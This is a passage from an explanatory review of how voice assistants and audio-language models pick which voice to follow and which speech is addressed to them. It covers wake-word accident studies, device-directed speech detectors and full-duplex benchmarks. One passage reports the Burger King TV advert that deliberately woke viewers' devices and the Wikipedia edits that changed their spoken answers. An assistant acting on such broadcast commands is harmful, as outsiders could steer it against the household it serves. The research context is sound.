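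The researchers next used the network to look for effects that nobody had tested properly in people. It predicted that moving a competitor sideways would help much more than moving it up or down, and that a target straight ahead would need less separation from its competitor than one off to the side. Experiments with 33 and 28 people confirmed these predictions.

Across 200 conditions, the network's scores accounted for about 96% of the variation in human scores and typically differed from them by 7 percentage points. The typical difference was larger for networks without this mechanism: 16 points when the network received the cue as extra input but had no built-in gains, 13 when the gains applied only at the first stage, and 22 when they applied only near the end. Griffith and colleagues accept that a large enough network might learn to do without built-in gains.

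The network's representation of the mixture came to resemble the target more than the competitor only in the later stages. The researchers call this "late selection", meaning selection in the later stages of processing sound. It does not support Deutsch and Deutsch, because the original debate was about whether selection comes before or after a listener works out the meaning.

#### Where it differed

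People reported the competitor's word slightly more often than the network did, perhaps because their attention sometimes lapsed. In the two experiments that tested the network's predictions, people did better than the network overall. They started at about its level and improved with practice, whereas the network could not learn during the test.

A more basic difference is that the network doesn't choose which voice to follow. Its gains depend only on the cue, which is supplied from outside, so nothing in the mixture can change them. A person's attention can shift to someone who says their name or shouts "fire", but the network's gains would stay the same. People can also direct their attention using a spoken description or memory, without a new sample of the voice. The model explains how a listener might follow the user in the kitchen after choosing to, but not how the listener makes that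 choice.

### Which voice is the foreground?

An assistant has to choose which voice to attend to, and the foreground talker is the one it selects. Several definitions instead treat the foreground as a property of the sound. If that property were loudness, a loud television would be the foreground even when a quiet user beside it was speaking to the assistant.

Suppose the user is two metres from the microphone and their voice reaches it at 53 decibels, while the television reaches it at 65. In one minute, voices on the television talk for 45 seconds and the user talks for four. The television is the foreground whether that means the loudest voice or the one that talks most. The user is the foreground only because the assistant is supposed to follow the user, and the assistant needs some evidence of who that is, such as a stored sample of their voice.

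Yang, Huzaifah and colleagues (2026), in *Foreground Voice Activity Detection*, try to do without a stored sample. Voice activity detection decides whether each short slice of sound contains speech. Ordinary detectors count everybody's speech, so an assistant using one may wait indefinitely for the user to finish because the television is still producing speech, or may stop its reply when someone in the background speaks. Yang and colleagues built a detector meant to respond only to the foreground talker, whom they define as the one with the greatest sustained presence.

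They taught the detector this distinction through the labels in its training data. They mixed other voices into recordings of one talker but labeled only the original talker's speech as speech. To measure the result, they counted how often the detector wrongly reported speech when the foreground talker was silent and someone else was talking.

When the foreground was 17 decibels louder than the competing voice, the new detector was wrong in about 5% of these slices. When it was 9 decibels louder, the new detector was wrong in at most 40%, while conventional detectors were wrong in more than 80%. A detector with a stored voice sample had an error rate of about 23% at every level but was much worse at detecting the foreground talker. At 31.25 slices a second, a 40% error rate would produce up to 125 false detections during ten seconds of background talk. In the kitchen example, the user was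 originally at 65 decibels and the advert at 55, a gap of 10 decibels, which is near the harder end of the test.

The detector also did well on recordings of loudspeakers in real rooms. Its error rate was 12% with a babble of voices, 7% with what the paper calls television speech in one place and telephone speech in another, and 6% with music, which contains no speech to confuse the detector.

Networks of the same design trained with conventional labels lost most of this selectivity. A different design trained with the new labels kept it, and a transformer that could use a longer stretch of sound was no better. Evidently, what a detector ignores depends more on which sounds were labeled as speech in training than on how much sound it can use.

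However, the competing voice in the training data was never louder on average than the foreground, and in the main test the foreground was always at least 9 decibels louder. The quiet user is 12 decibels below the television, well outside both ranges. The definition would also fail in that case, because the television has much more sustained presence than the user. It suits telephone calls better, which made up much of the training data and in which the caller usually talks more than anyone in the background.

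### Telling a model whom to follow

A user or developer can tell an audio-language model which voice to follow. In *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks*, Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy (2025) tested how well this works. They mixed recordings of a man and a woman reading different stories, each about three minutes long, at equal levels. Forty people, half of them native speakers of Hindi and half of Kannada, listened to a mixture in their own language and another in English. They were told to follow either the man or the woman, and then answered ten multiple-choice questions about each story, each with four options. Six models received the same kind of recordings and instructions.

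The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the chosen story, followed by the percentage for the other one.

| Listener | Hindi | Kannada | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.0 / 59.0 | 80.8 / 45.0 | 72.5 / 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 / 82.5 | 88.5 / 82.0 | 87.8 / 82.3 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 83.5 / 82.0 | 73.0 / 70.5 | 85.8 / 84.8 |

People missed much of the story they weren't following. They scored 32 to 36 points lower on it than on the chosen story in their native language, and 12 points lower in English, their second language. The models scored almost equally well on both stories, and the newer models that have since replaced them may do even better. With three voices, the models' scores fell, but the gaps generally stayed small. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 66% of Kannada questions about the chosen story and 63.5% about the others.

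Kankanala and colleagues call this a lack of selectivity combined with superhuman ability. The superhuman ability is well supported for the larger models. The lack of selectivity is less certain, because the questions asked about both stories. A model told to focus only on the woman and then asked what happened to the man's character has conflicting instructions, and answering correctly may be the more helpful choice. The test shows that the model retains the words it was told to ignore, but not that they would affect its answers about the woman's story.

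People's scores on the ignored story are also surprisingly high compared with the 27% that Teoh and colleagues measured. In Teoh's study, the two voices seemed to come from opposite sides, and the ignored story was played in a jumbled order. Kankanala and colleagues played the same mixture to both ears, and their ignored story was complete. Some of their questions may also have been easy to guess, and they did not test people who had heard neither story.

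### When the sound is irrelevant

A more direct way to test whether a model can ignore sound is to add sound unrelated to the task. In *Selective Listening*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave four fairly small audio-language models written multiple-choice questions, once without audio and once with either environmental noise or somebody reading from a book.

Environmental sound changed 16% of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's answers on one large set of questions, but its accuracy barely changed (67.42% to 67.58%) because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The model changed 817 answers from right to wrong, 840 from wrong to right, and 598 from one wrong answer to another. Background speech changed 19% of Qwen's answers and 41% of Phi-4-Multimodal's, and it lowered Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy from 64% to 57%.

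This differs somewhat from human distraction. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which even silent audio changed models' answers, so part of the effect comes from having any audio input. Speech usually interfered more than environmental sound, though, which suggests that the content matters too.

The researchers then looked for a place inside each model where they could weaken the audio signal. Reducing the output of one late audio layer in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to a quarter made its answers more stable but raised the word error rate in transcription from 18% to 99%. They therefore added a switch that weakens the audio signal unless the written instruction explicitly calls for the audio.

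The switch made answers more stable in all 16 combinations of model, question set and sound, although some of the improvements were small enough to be due to chance. At best it prevented about 30% of the changes. Environmental sound changed 13% of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's answers on the large question set with the switch, down from 16% without it.

A switch like this would be of little use in the kitchen, because the user's request is itself sound and the model cannot turn down the audio without losing the request. The model has to use one part of the recording and ignore another.

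### Attention in a transformer

The word "attention" also names an operation in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. This operation calculates weighted sums, and having it does not by itself mean that a model has selective attention.

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors. In an audio model, one vector might stand for a fraction of a second of sound. To update the vector at position i, the network calculates a score s for every position j that it can use, converts the scores into weights, and adds up the corresponding vectors v in proportion:

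w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

output(i) = Σⱼ w(i, j) · v(j)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to one, even if nothing in the recording is worth following. The network repeats this calculation many times in parallel at each layer, with different scores each time.

Griffith and colleagues note that this operation, unlike a listener's attention, is not directed at a particular sound source. If the user and the advert talk during the same fraction of a second, a single vector may carry both voices, and the weight scales both equally. The weight alone cannot separate the voices, though other parts of the network might.

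Weights are also hard to interpret. A large weight on the advert could mean that the model is about to act on it or is using it to work out which words to leave out. A small weight doesn't necessarily mean that the model is ignoring the advert, because an earlier layer may already have copied the advert's words into other vectors. Unusual weights can still be a useful warning sign, as in the detector that Chen and colleagues tested against hidden prompt injections.

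A transformer can learn to listen selectively, and the attention operation may well be part of how it does so. Evidence that a model listens selectively has to come from its behaviour. When the recording stays the same, changing the instruction should change which voice determines the answer, and changing the other voice's words should not affect the answer. Kankanala and colleagues varied which voice the model had to follow, but nobody in these studies changed the ignored voice's words to see whether the answer changed.

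## Addressed and overheard speech

An assistant can follow the right voice and still act on words meant for someone else. A user in the kitchen might ask it for a timer, then ask a friend to pass the salt. Both requests have the same voice and loudness, but only the request for the timer is addressed speech.

### What makes speech addressed

Whether speech is addressed depends on the talker's intention, which no property of the sound can establish. If someone leans across a smart speaker and loudly tells a friend to turn off the lights, the command is clear and nearby but not meant for the assistant. A faint, mumbled "ten, I think" from the far side of the room is addressed to the assistant if it answers the assistant's question about the timer, even though it isn't phrased as a command.

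People also mention an assistant without talking to it. *Device-directed Utterance Detection* (Mallidi, Maas and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Amazon, gives a real transcript as an example: "talk to alexa but we're talking to danny right now". A device that listened only for its name would wrongly treat this as addressed to it.

Thinking aloud is harder to classify because the speaker's intention can be vague. The patent *Prosodic and lexical addressee detection* points out that a person using a system alone may be addressing either the system or themselves. Someone who mutters "how long do eggs take?" while cooking may be asking nobody in particular but might still welcome an answer.

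A wake word in an advert can be either addressed or overheard speech. If the advertiser included it to wake viewers' devices, it is addressed to those devices, even if the viewers dislike it. If an actor says it to a fictional device in the scene, it is overheard speech.

Researchers can't observe a speaker's intentions directly, so they have people label recordings. In *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled each segment of conversation from homes and offices, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement about which speech was meant for the device was 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even careful listeners sometimes disagree, so some of a classifier's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

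### A convention in place of a judgement

A wake word is a convention that lets a device detect a pattern of sound instead of working out what the talker intends. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) found that a first-generation Amazon Echo's model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes. The Echo normally woke when the detector's score passed 0.57 out of 1, but it lowered this threshold to 0.43 while playing music or during a call, presumably to help users interrupt over its own sound.

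A wake word works somewhat like a person's name. However, people often miss their name when it is spoken by a voice they are ignoring, while the detector checks all the sound it receives. A person who hears their name can also work out whether somebody is calling them or talking about them, a step skipped by a device that assumes anyone who says the wake word is addressing it.

### Accidental activations

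Two studies from 2020 measured how often smart speakers activate by mistake. Schönherr and colleagues played 13 samples of English audio, each 24 hours long, to 11 smart speakers. The samples included television series, news, people reading aloud and recorded dinner parties. Sensors on the indicator lights registered each activation. The team played every sample twice, replayed each suspected trigger ten times to confirm it, and checked whether the recording contained the wake word. The table gives the results for the seven speakers with English wake words.

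| Wake word | Activations without the wake word | Activations with the wake word in the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana / Hey Cortana | 198 | 0 |
| Alexa | 100 | 6 |
| Computer | 80 | 43 |
| Amazon | 67 | 67 |
| Echo | 43 | 9 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | 0 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 2 |

The middle column counts the usual kind of accident, in which the device misheard something, as when Siri woke to "a city". Nearly all the triggers were speech, although a car horn in *The Simpsons* woke Alexa. Six hours of recorded environmental noise woke none of the speakers.

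Researchers usually leave out the cases in the last column because the device did what its designers intended. But nobody in those recordings was talking to the device, so they are still errors about who was addressed. Of the 67 cases for "Amazon", 62 came from news programmes, with 49 of those referring to the company and 13 to rainforest fires. Even a detector that never misheard "Amazon" would have prevented only half of that device's false activations.

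Longer wake words are somewhat less likely to be triggered by accident, and Schönherr and colleagues recommend using two words. But "Echo" is the shortest of these wake words and did better than most, so length is not the only factor. It also seems to matter how different the phrase sounds from common words, which depends on the language. In German, "am Sonntag" (on Sunday), which weather forecasters say often, can wake a speaker that is listening for "Amazon".

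Many accidental activations end quickly. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft all checked the wake word again on their servers. Only 8 of 197 accidental triggers for Cortana passed this check, compared with roughly half for some other wake words, so the speaker that woke most often was not the most likely to act on a stray command. But even a rejected trigger on the Echo sent a second or two of sound to Amazon. The 2022 journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers*, describes a published set of more than 350 verified triggers, while the 2020 version had more than 1,000, so the counts in the table may be somewhat high.

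Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of Netflix series to seven smart speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. In the American tests, the Cortana speaker had 54 distinct accidental activations, an Echo Dot listening for "Echo" had 53 and Apple's HomePod had 51, or about 0.4 an hour each. The paper's headline figure of 0.95 an hour comes from one device, the Google Home Mini, during one series, *The West Wing*. Unclear speech seemed to cause accidental activations, as *Narcos* triggered the most relative to its amount of dialogue, mostly from Spanish and poorly pronounced English.

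The two studies found very different activation rates for the HomePod. One recorded 51 activations in 134 hours of material, about 13 times the rate of the other, which recorded 9 in 312 hours. Different software and different programmes may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that most accidental activations do not repeat reliably. Dubois and colleagues counted an activation even if it happened only once, and the majority recurred in less than a quarter of their repetitions. Schönherr and colleagues kept only triggers that worked again on replay. A household hears most sounds only once, so the first method probably comes closer to what it would experience. Manufacturers have had six years since then to improve their detectors.

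An accidental activation leads to an unintended instruction only if the device then picks up something that resembles a request. Most activations in the Dubois study were short, but a tenth of the HomePod's lasted at least ten seconds, long enough for someone on television to say "order more coffee".

### Broadcasts that wake devices

A broadcast can wake devices in many homes at once. In 2017, Google's Super Bowl advert for Google Home did so, seemingly by accident (Fortune, 2017). IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices* (2017) also mentions a news segment on a San Diego station that January. The newsreaders were talking to their audience, so the devices that responded had overheard them.

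In April, Burger King deliberately used a TV ad to trigger viewers' voice assistants. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*, an actor faced the camera and asked Google about the Whopper burger, and phones and speakers around the country read out the ingredients from Wikipedia. Anyone who could edit the Wikipedia page could try to change the answer, and pranksters added cyanide and toenails to the page.

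Google soon stopped its devices from responding to the advert. Burger King aired slightly different versions the same evening, and these worked.

Amazon's defence against broadcasts relies on acoustic fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of known recordings. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined stored 50 fingerprints and received about 40 new ones a week, mostly for current adverts for Amazon products. Amazon's servers held a larger set. They could also detect a live broadcast when many devices sent the same sound at the same moment, and then signal the devices to stop. The method does not help with a remark heard in only one home, and it can make mistakes, since it sometimes found matches in adverts that were not in the Echo's list.

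### Detecting address without a wake word

Device-directed speech detection means classifying an utterance as meant for the assistant or not, without relying on a wake word. Manufacturers want it mainly for follow-up requests, so that users need not repeat "Alexa" before every sentence. A detector can draw on several kinds of evidence:

- People tend to speak to devices more loudly, slowly and deliberately than to each other, and at a higher pitch. Shriberg, Stolcke and Ravuri, in *Addressee Detection for Dialog Systems Using Temporal and Spectral Dimensions*, built detectors on changes in speech rhythm and vocal effort.
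- Requests are often short and orderly ("play popular music"), while conversation rambles.
- A speech recogniser built for requests is less sure of itself when it hears something else. If it finds many competing transcripts for the same sound, the utterance was probably not a request.
- Earlier speech can settle an ambiguous case. "Turn it up a bit" is a likely request just after the user has asked for music.

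Mallidi and colleagues combined the first three. One neural network reduced the sound of an utterance to two numbers, and another did the same for the transcript. They added 18 numbers measuring the speech recogniser's uncertainty. A final network used all 22 to score how likely it was that the user had addressed the device.

The device accepts an utterance if its score reaches some threshold, and it can then make two kinds of error:

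false acceptance rate = overheard utterances accepted / all overheard utterances

false rejection rate = addressed utterances rejected / all addressed utterances

Raising the detector's threshold lowers the share of overheard utterances it accepts and raises the share of addressed utterances it rejects. The equal error rate is the value of these two rates at the threshold where they are equal. A detector with an equal error rate of 5% can therefore be set to accept 5% of overheard utterances and reject 5% of addressed ones.

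*Learning when to listen* (Shriberg, Stolcke and colleagues, 2012) studied people who talked both to a computer and to each other. Apple researchers later trained language models to judge from the sound, the transcript and the recogniser's signals whether the user had addressed the device. *Multimodal Data and Resource Efficient Device-directed Speech Detection with Large Foundation Models* (Wagner, Churchill and colleagues, 2023) used models with 7 billion parameters. *A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models* (Wagner, Churchill and colleagues, 2024) mostly used the much smaller GPT-2. The table shows equal error rates for each kind of evidence alone and for all of them together.

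| System | Words | Sound | Recogniser's signals | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shriberg and colleagues, 2012 | 23.1% | 12.6% | Not used | 11.1% |
| Mallidi and colleagues, 2018 | 20.1% | 10.9% | 9.3% | 5.2% |
| Wagner and colleagues, 2023 | 13.0% | 9.3% | 36.9% | 8.2% |
| Wagner and colleagues, 2024 | 12.7% | 11.0% | 28.1% | 8.1% |

A larger version of GPT-2 lowered the 2024 result to 6.5%. The 2018 system still has the lowest rate, but this doesn't mean that detectors have got worse, because each team tested on its own recordings. An equal error rate depends as much on how hard the recordings are as on the detector. Comparisons within a row are safer, and in every row the combination has a lower error rate than the best single kind of evidence.

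The recogniser's signals were the best single cue for Amazon and by far the worst for Apple. Amazon used 18 such signals and Apple used only four, from a different recogniser, which may explain much of the gap. *Streaming ResLSTM with Causal Mean Aggregation for Device-Directed Utterance Detection* (2020) notes that these signals take more computation than acoustic features, and that some are not ready until the utterance ends.

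In 2012, systems that used only a speaker's words to detect speech addressed to them worked well for commands but confused free-form requests with talk between people. Much of what people now say to assistants is free-form, so the sound of the voice may have become the more important cue. That cue could also weaken if people start speaking to fluent assistants much as they speak to each other.

### What the previous request adds

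Some utterances can't be classified on their own because they can sound the same whether the talker is addressing a person or a device. Kim and colleagues give "turn that on" and "do it again" as examples.

Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues (2024), in *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models*, measured how much the previous request helps in deciding whether a follow-up utterance is meant for the assistant. They recorded 1,300 people who asked an assistant questions while solving tasks such as crosswords together. They trained a language model to decide this from text alone, giving it the speech recogniser's eight best guesses at the words. At a threshold where the model missed 10% of follow-up requests, it wrongly accepted 8.3% of the other utterances. When it also received the previous request, that rate fell to 4.8%.

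The language model needed this training. With only a prompt describing the task, the same model accepted 47% of overheard utterances, and adding the previous request raised this to 75%. The model, Vicuna, dates from 2023, and a current one would probably follow such a prompt better.

Kim and colleagues at Attention Labs built a detector that classifies speech as addressed or overheard before any transcription. It uses several microphones to suppress sound from other directions, scores how the utterance sounds, then adjusts the score based on the last eight seconds of interaction. Using sound alone, it caught 83% of addressed speech, and 89% of the speech it accepted was addressed. Adding a camera to show posture and gaze raised these figures to 93% and 97%. The camera helped most when four people were in a noisy room.

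They attribute much of this performance to the eight seconds of history. Without the history step, the camera version caught 55% of addressed speech, down from 93%. This drop is hard to reconcile with the design, because the step can lower a score or leave it alone but never raise it, so removing it should not make the detector miss more requests. The Apple experiment is better evidence that history helps.

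Conversation history can also mislead the detector, as when a user speaks to the device, then turns to a friend and says "do it again", which sounds like another request. Television is a more common problem, especially when a character asks a question. The detector wrongly accepted 2.1% of overheard speech in general but 7.8% with a television on. A stricter threshold cut the second figure to 3.4% but made the detector miss another 6% of real requests.

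### Why a 5% error rate is high

Most speech in a home is not addressed to the assistant, so a detector with a low error rate can still produce many false activations. Suppose people in a kitchen say 200 things, 10 of them to the assistant, and the detector misclassifies 5% of the addressed utterances and 5% of the rest. On average, it will accept 9.5 of the 10 addressed utterances and 9.5 of the other 190, so half of its activations will be false.

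In general, if a fraction p of utterances is addressed, the share of activations that are correct is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f]

where r is the false rejection rate and f is the false acceptance rate.

Test sets can hide this effect. Mallidi and colleagues tested on 38,000 addressed utterances and 12,000 overheard ones. At their equal error rate of 5.2%, the detector would accept about 36,000 addressed utterances and 624 overheard ones, so 98% of its activations would be correct. With the same error rates in the kitchen, only about half of its activations would be correct. At the rates Kim and colleagues measured, the 190 overheard utterances would cause about four false activations in general and 15 with the television on.

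A wake word's rate of accidental activation is hard to improve on. Kim and colleagues assume about 100 stretches of speech an hour in a home, so 200 utterances would take two hours. In that time, the worst smart speakers in the Dubois study would have activated by accident less than once on average.

An utterance is more likely to be meant for the assistant if it comes right after a request. In the Apple recordings, about one in five follow-up utterances was addressed to the assistant. At that rate, 40 of 200 utterances would be for the assistant, and a detector with a 5% error rate would accept 38 of those and 8 of the other 160. This is a good reason to require a wake word to start a conversation and drop it only for follow-ups.

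### What users and developers can adjust

Manufacturers let customers adjust part of this trade-off. In April 2020, for example, Google added a setting that changes how readily its assistant responds to the wake word. According to Schönherr and colleagues, a stored voice profile on a smart speaker personalises the answers but does not affect whether the device wakes, because manufacturers want guests to be able to use the speaker.

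Amazon's follow-up mode lets Alexa take further requests without the wake word, and Amazon has described a detector like that of Mallidi and colleagues for separating these requests from background speech. Google's proactive audio setting, for developers who build on its Gemini models, leaves more of the decision to the model, which can stay silent when it judges that speech is not meant for it. In a session that stays open all evening, the model makes that judgement at the unfavourable odds of the kitchen example, which are worse than the odds after a wake word.

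Users can also mute the microphone, but then they can't use the device by voice. In earlier research that Schönherr and colleagues review, most participants said they would rather unplug the speaker than press the mute button. The team proposes a spoken alternative, in which the user tells Alexa to ignore them and later says its name three times to bring it back.

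## How conversational models treat speech meant for others

A device-directed speech detector labels each utterance as meant for the device or not. Most conversational models don't output such a label, so researchers have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it distinguished speech meant for someone else. Suppose a user who is asking how to thicken a soup breaks off to say "Anna, could you let the dog out?" and then finishes the question. The model should stay silent during the remark to Anna, then answer the question about the soup without mentioning the dog.

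No one of these measures means much without the others, since a model that never spoke would pass the first two.

### Speech that overlaps the assistant's answer

*FULL-DUPLEX-BENCH V1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model does when somebody speaks while the model is answering. In 100 recordings, the user makes a side remark to another person, such as "Hey Grandma, I'm fine." In another 100, a different voice in the background talks about something unrelated. In both cases, the model should continue its answer. The benchmark also includes 200 real interruptions, where the model should stop and respond to the user.

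All the speech was synthetic. To suggest that the user had turned away from the device, the researchers made the side remarks 8 decibels quieter, dulled their high frequencies and added faint reflections. They made the background speech 15 decibels quieter and muffled it more, as if it came from across a room. GPT-4o then used a transcript of what each model said next to judge whether the model had answered the overlapping speech, resumed its earlier answer, expressed confusion, or done something else, including falling silent.

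Developers have since run the same test on newer systems. *JoyAI-Talker* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Live and for Joy-Duplex, which the team built at the Chinese company JD.com. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a system the team built at AveraLabs. The table shows percentages of recordings.

| System | Answered real interruptions | Answered side remarks | Resumed after side remarks | Answered background speech | Resumed after background speech |
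|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78 | 91 | 2 | 93 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33 | 0 | 99 | 70 | 30 |
| Amazon Nova Sonic | 24 | 10 | 90 | 1 | 98 |
| Freeze-Omni | 72 | 58 | 25 | 63 | 25 |
| Moshi | 50 | 20 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 77 | 27 | 66 | 28 | 66 |
| Joy-Duplex | 88 | 17 | 72 | 10 | 85 |
| AveraLabs system | 42 | 8 | 25 | 6 | 23 |

GPT-4o Realtime stopped talking an average of 0.18 seconds after a side remark began, about the length of a syllable, so it can't have determined by then whom the remark was for. It could have resumed its answer after hearing the whole remark, but it almost always replied to the remark instead.

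Nova Sonic made the opposite mistake. It ignored nearly all the side remarks and background speech, but it also answered only 24% of the user's real interruptions, so much of its apparent selectivity may be a tendency to keep talking. Oddly, Gemini 2.0 Flash Live never answered the user's side remarks but answered 70% of the fainter remarks from a stranger.

The newer systems are better at answering real interruptions while ignoring speech meant for others. Gemini 3.1 Live answered 77% of real interruptions but also a little over a quarter of the speech meant for others. Joy-Duplex did better on both measures. It uses a small separate model that transcribes incoming speech and, when a phrase seems complete, either accepts it as a request or rejects it. The main model speaks only after the small model accepts a phrase.

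Joy-Duplex's developers ran both tests themselves. With 100 recordings per condition, its lead over Gemini on side remarks (17% against 27%) could be due to chance, but its lead on background speech is probably real.

The AveraLabs system rarely answered speech meant for others, but it resumed its own answer only about a quarter of the time. In about two-thirds of cases it fell silent, said something irrelevant or expressed confusion. Someone using it in a busy kitchen would often lose the rest of an answer when another person spoke.

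### Remarks in the middle of a request

In the "Ignore" test from Dong and colleagues, the overheard speech comes while the user is still making a request, as in the soup example. In one case, a customer describing a sofa asks Nadia to hold a water bottle, then mentions a narrow doorway. Of the 400 recordings, half contain a side remark by the user and half contain another person's voice in the background.

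The first score is the share of recordings in which the model stays silent during the overheard speech. Replies of up to three words, such as "mm-hm", count as silence. For the second score, GPT-5.4 checks whether the overheard speech influenced the model's later reply. A reply that offered to hold the bottle, or merely mentioned it, would fail.

The median of the 14 models was 75.4% on the first score and 94.0% on "Wait", where the model must stay silent while the user pauses or keeps talking. The models evidently have more trouble staying silent during speech meant for others, but the comparison is not quite fair. In two of the three Wait conditions, the model only has to stay silent for a pause of at most a second, while a side remark gives it more time to make a mistake. The Wait recordings are also real conversations, whereas the Ignore recordings are synthetic.

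The second score covers only the recordings in which the model passed the first. To find how often a model did both, the two have to be multiplied:

P(silent and uninfluenced) = P(silent) × P(uninfluenced, given silent)

OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 handled the overheard speech correctly in about 69% of recordings (0.935 × 0.738), which is lower than either published score.

The table gives this joint rate for seven of the models. The last column comes from a different test by the same researchers, with no overheard speech. It shows how often the model began replying within three seconds of an ordinary request and then addressed what the user wanted. All figures are percentages.

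| Model | Silent during overheard speech | Reply uninfluenced, given silent | Both | Suitable reply to an ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 93.5 | 73.8 | 69 | 64 |
| Grok Voice | 98.5 | 75.4 | 74 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 79.0 | 81.3 | 64 | 77 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 68.5 | 79.9 | 55 | 74 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 72.8 | 83.8 | 61 | 36 |
| Lychee-FD | 80.8 | 97.5 | 79 | 7 |
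| Voila | 99.0 | 82.6 | 82 | 20 |

The first four models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through their developers' services. Two open models, Voila and Lychee-FD, have the highest joint rates, but they seldom gave a suitable reply to an ordinary request, and a model whose replies are mostly unrelated to what was said will rarely mention the water bottle.

The scoring rules may also favour models that often don't reply. In the Wait test, a model that never replies fails the second score. The Ignore test has no such rule, so GPT-5.4 could give a passing score to a model that said nothing. The joint rates are more informative for the closed models, which usually answer.

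#### The user's own voice is the harder case

The closed models handled background speech from another person much better than side remarks from the user. When another person spoke in the background, they stayed silent and gave a reply unaffected by that speech in 87% to 99% of recordings. When the user made a side remark, GPT-Realtime-2.1 did both in 51% of recordings, Grok Voice in 50%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in 39% and Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime in 21%.

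A background speaker has a different voice, which in these recordings is also much fainter and duller. A side remark sounds more like the rest of the request, so the model has to rely more on the words. These models therefore seem better at telling voices apart than at working out whom one voice is addressing. Gemini 2.0 Flash Live showed the reverse pattern in the earlier benchmark, so this may not hold for every model.

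GPT-Realtime-2.1 stayed silent during 95% of the user's side remarks, but only 54% of its replies after those silences left the remark out. It probably stayed silent because the user had not finished talking. A model that always waits for the end of the user's turn will pass the silence test even if it does not detect that some of the words were meant for someone else. It may then treat a side remark about a water bottle, for example, as part of the request.

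When a side remark came during its own answer, however, GPT-Realtime-2.1 kept talking through only 3% of such remarks, compared with 32% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 35% for Grok Voice and 60% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime. Dong and colleagues counted any gap of more than half a second as stopping, even if the model then resumed, so these figures look worse than those of Lin and colleagues. Still, a model that waits while the user speaks and also stops for any voice could simply be going quiet whenever somebody else talks.

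### An assistant among several people

The assistant serves one user in both of these benchmarks, but in *Duplex-MPE* it shares a room with three or four people, any of whom may ask it for something. The researchers wrote 2,000 scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 5 and used synthetic voices for all speakers. Conversations last about 100 seconds on average and follow a spoken instruction of about half a minute, which tells the model that it is called Aria and should respond only when somebody speaks directly to it.

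In one scenario, four classmates are choosing where to eat. Three each suggest a place and give its price per person, and the fourth asks Aria which is cheapest. Later, somebody asks Siri about a bus, and somebody else mutters about how much money they have left. Aria should answer the question about prices and leave the bus question to Siri.

The table shows how eight models with published weights performed when the request named Aria. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the difference between how often each model spoke when it should have and how often it spoke when it shouldn't have.

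| Model | Spoke after the request to it | Correct, when it spoke | Spoke when it should have been silent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 95.5% | 45.3% | 7.3% | 88 |
| Voila | 80.5% | 1.2% | 16.0% | 64 |
| Realtime-Venus-Audio | 91.1% | 23.4% | 39.7% | 51 |
| Moshika-RL-Seamless | 99.3% | 2.0% | 52.5% | 47 |
| FLM-Audio | 95.1% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 35 |
| Moshi | 81.5% | 1.4% | 72.5% | 9 |
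| PersonaPlex | 99.0% | 2.2% | 95.9% | 3 |
| Freeze-Omni | 4.3% | 0.0% | 17.5% | −13 |

A model that spoke at random would have a gap near zero, however talkative it was, and PersonaPlex comes close to this. It "responded" to 99% of requests because it was nearly always talking, and it stayed quiet in only 840 of the 20,360 periods when it should have been silent. Its setup may have contributed, because the researchers followed its official example and also told it to be a wise and friendly teacher who answers questions and gives advice.

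Freeze-Omni has the opposite problem. It stayed silent in 82% of the periods that called for silence, but it spoke after only 4% of the requests addressed to it, and none of its answers were correct.

Even the first column overstates how often the models responded, because it counts any speech after the request, including speech that had started earlier. FLM-Audio was already talking at the end of 41% of the requests, so it can hardly have been responding to them.

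MiniCPM-o 4.5 was clearly the most selective. It wrongly responded to 4.0% of requests meant for another person or device (186 of 4,704) and 9.2% of statements, which is odd, since a request seems more likely to prompt a response. Fewer than half of its answers were correct, so only about 43% of requests addressed to it got a correct answer.

Even MiniCPM-o would interrupt often enough to be annoying in daily use. Each conversation contains about ten turns that call for silence, so a 7.3% failure rate produces about three intrusions in every four conversations, or roughly 27 per hour of talk. The highest rate that Dubois and colleagues reported for a smart speaker was 0.95 accidental activations an hour, during one television series. The scripts are a harder test than television, because people in them often mention Aria or talk to another device. But the difference is large enough to show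 that a wake word still helps prevent unwanted responses.

Some of the intrusions were answers to other people's questions. When the classmate asked Siri about the bus, Moshika-RL-Seamless replied, "From campus to Ninth and Pine takes about fifteen minutes."

### Does it help to say the assistant's name?

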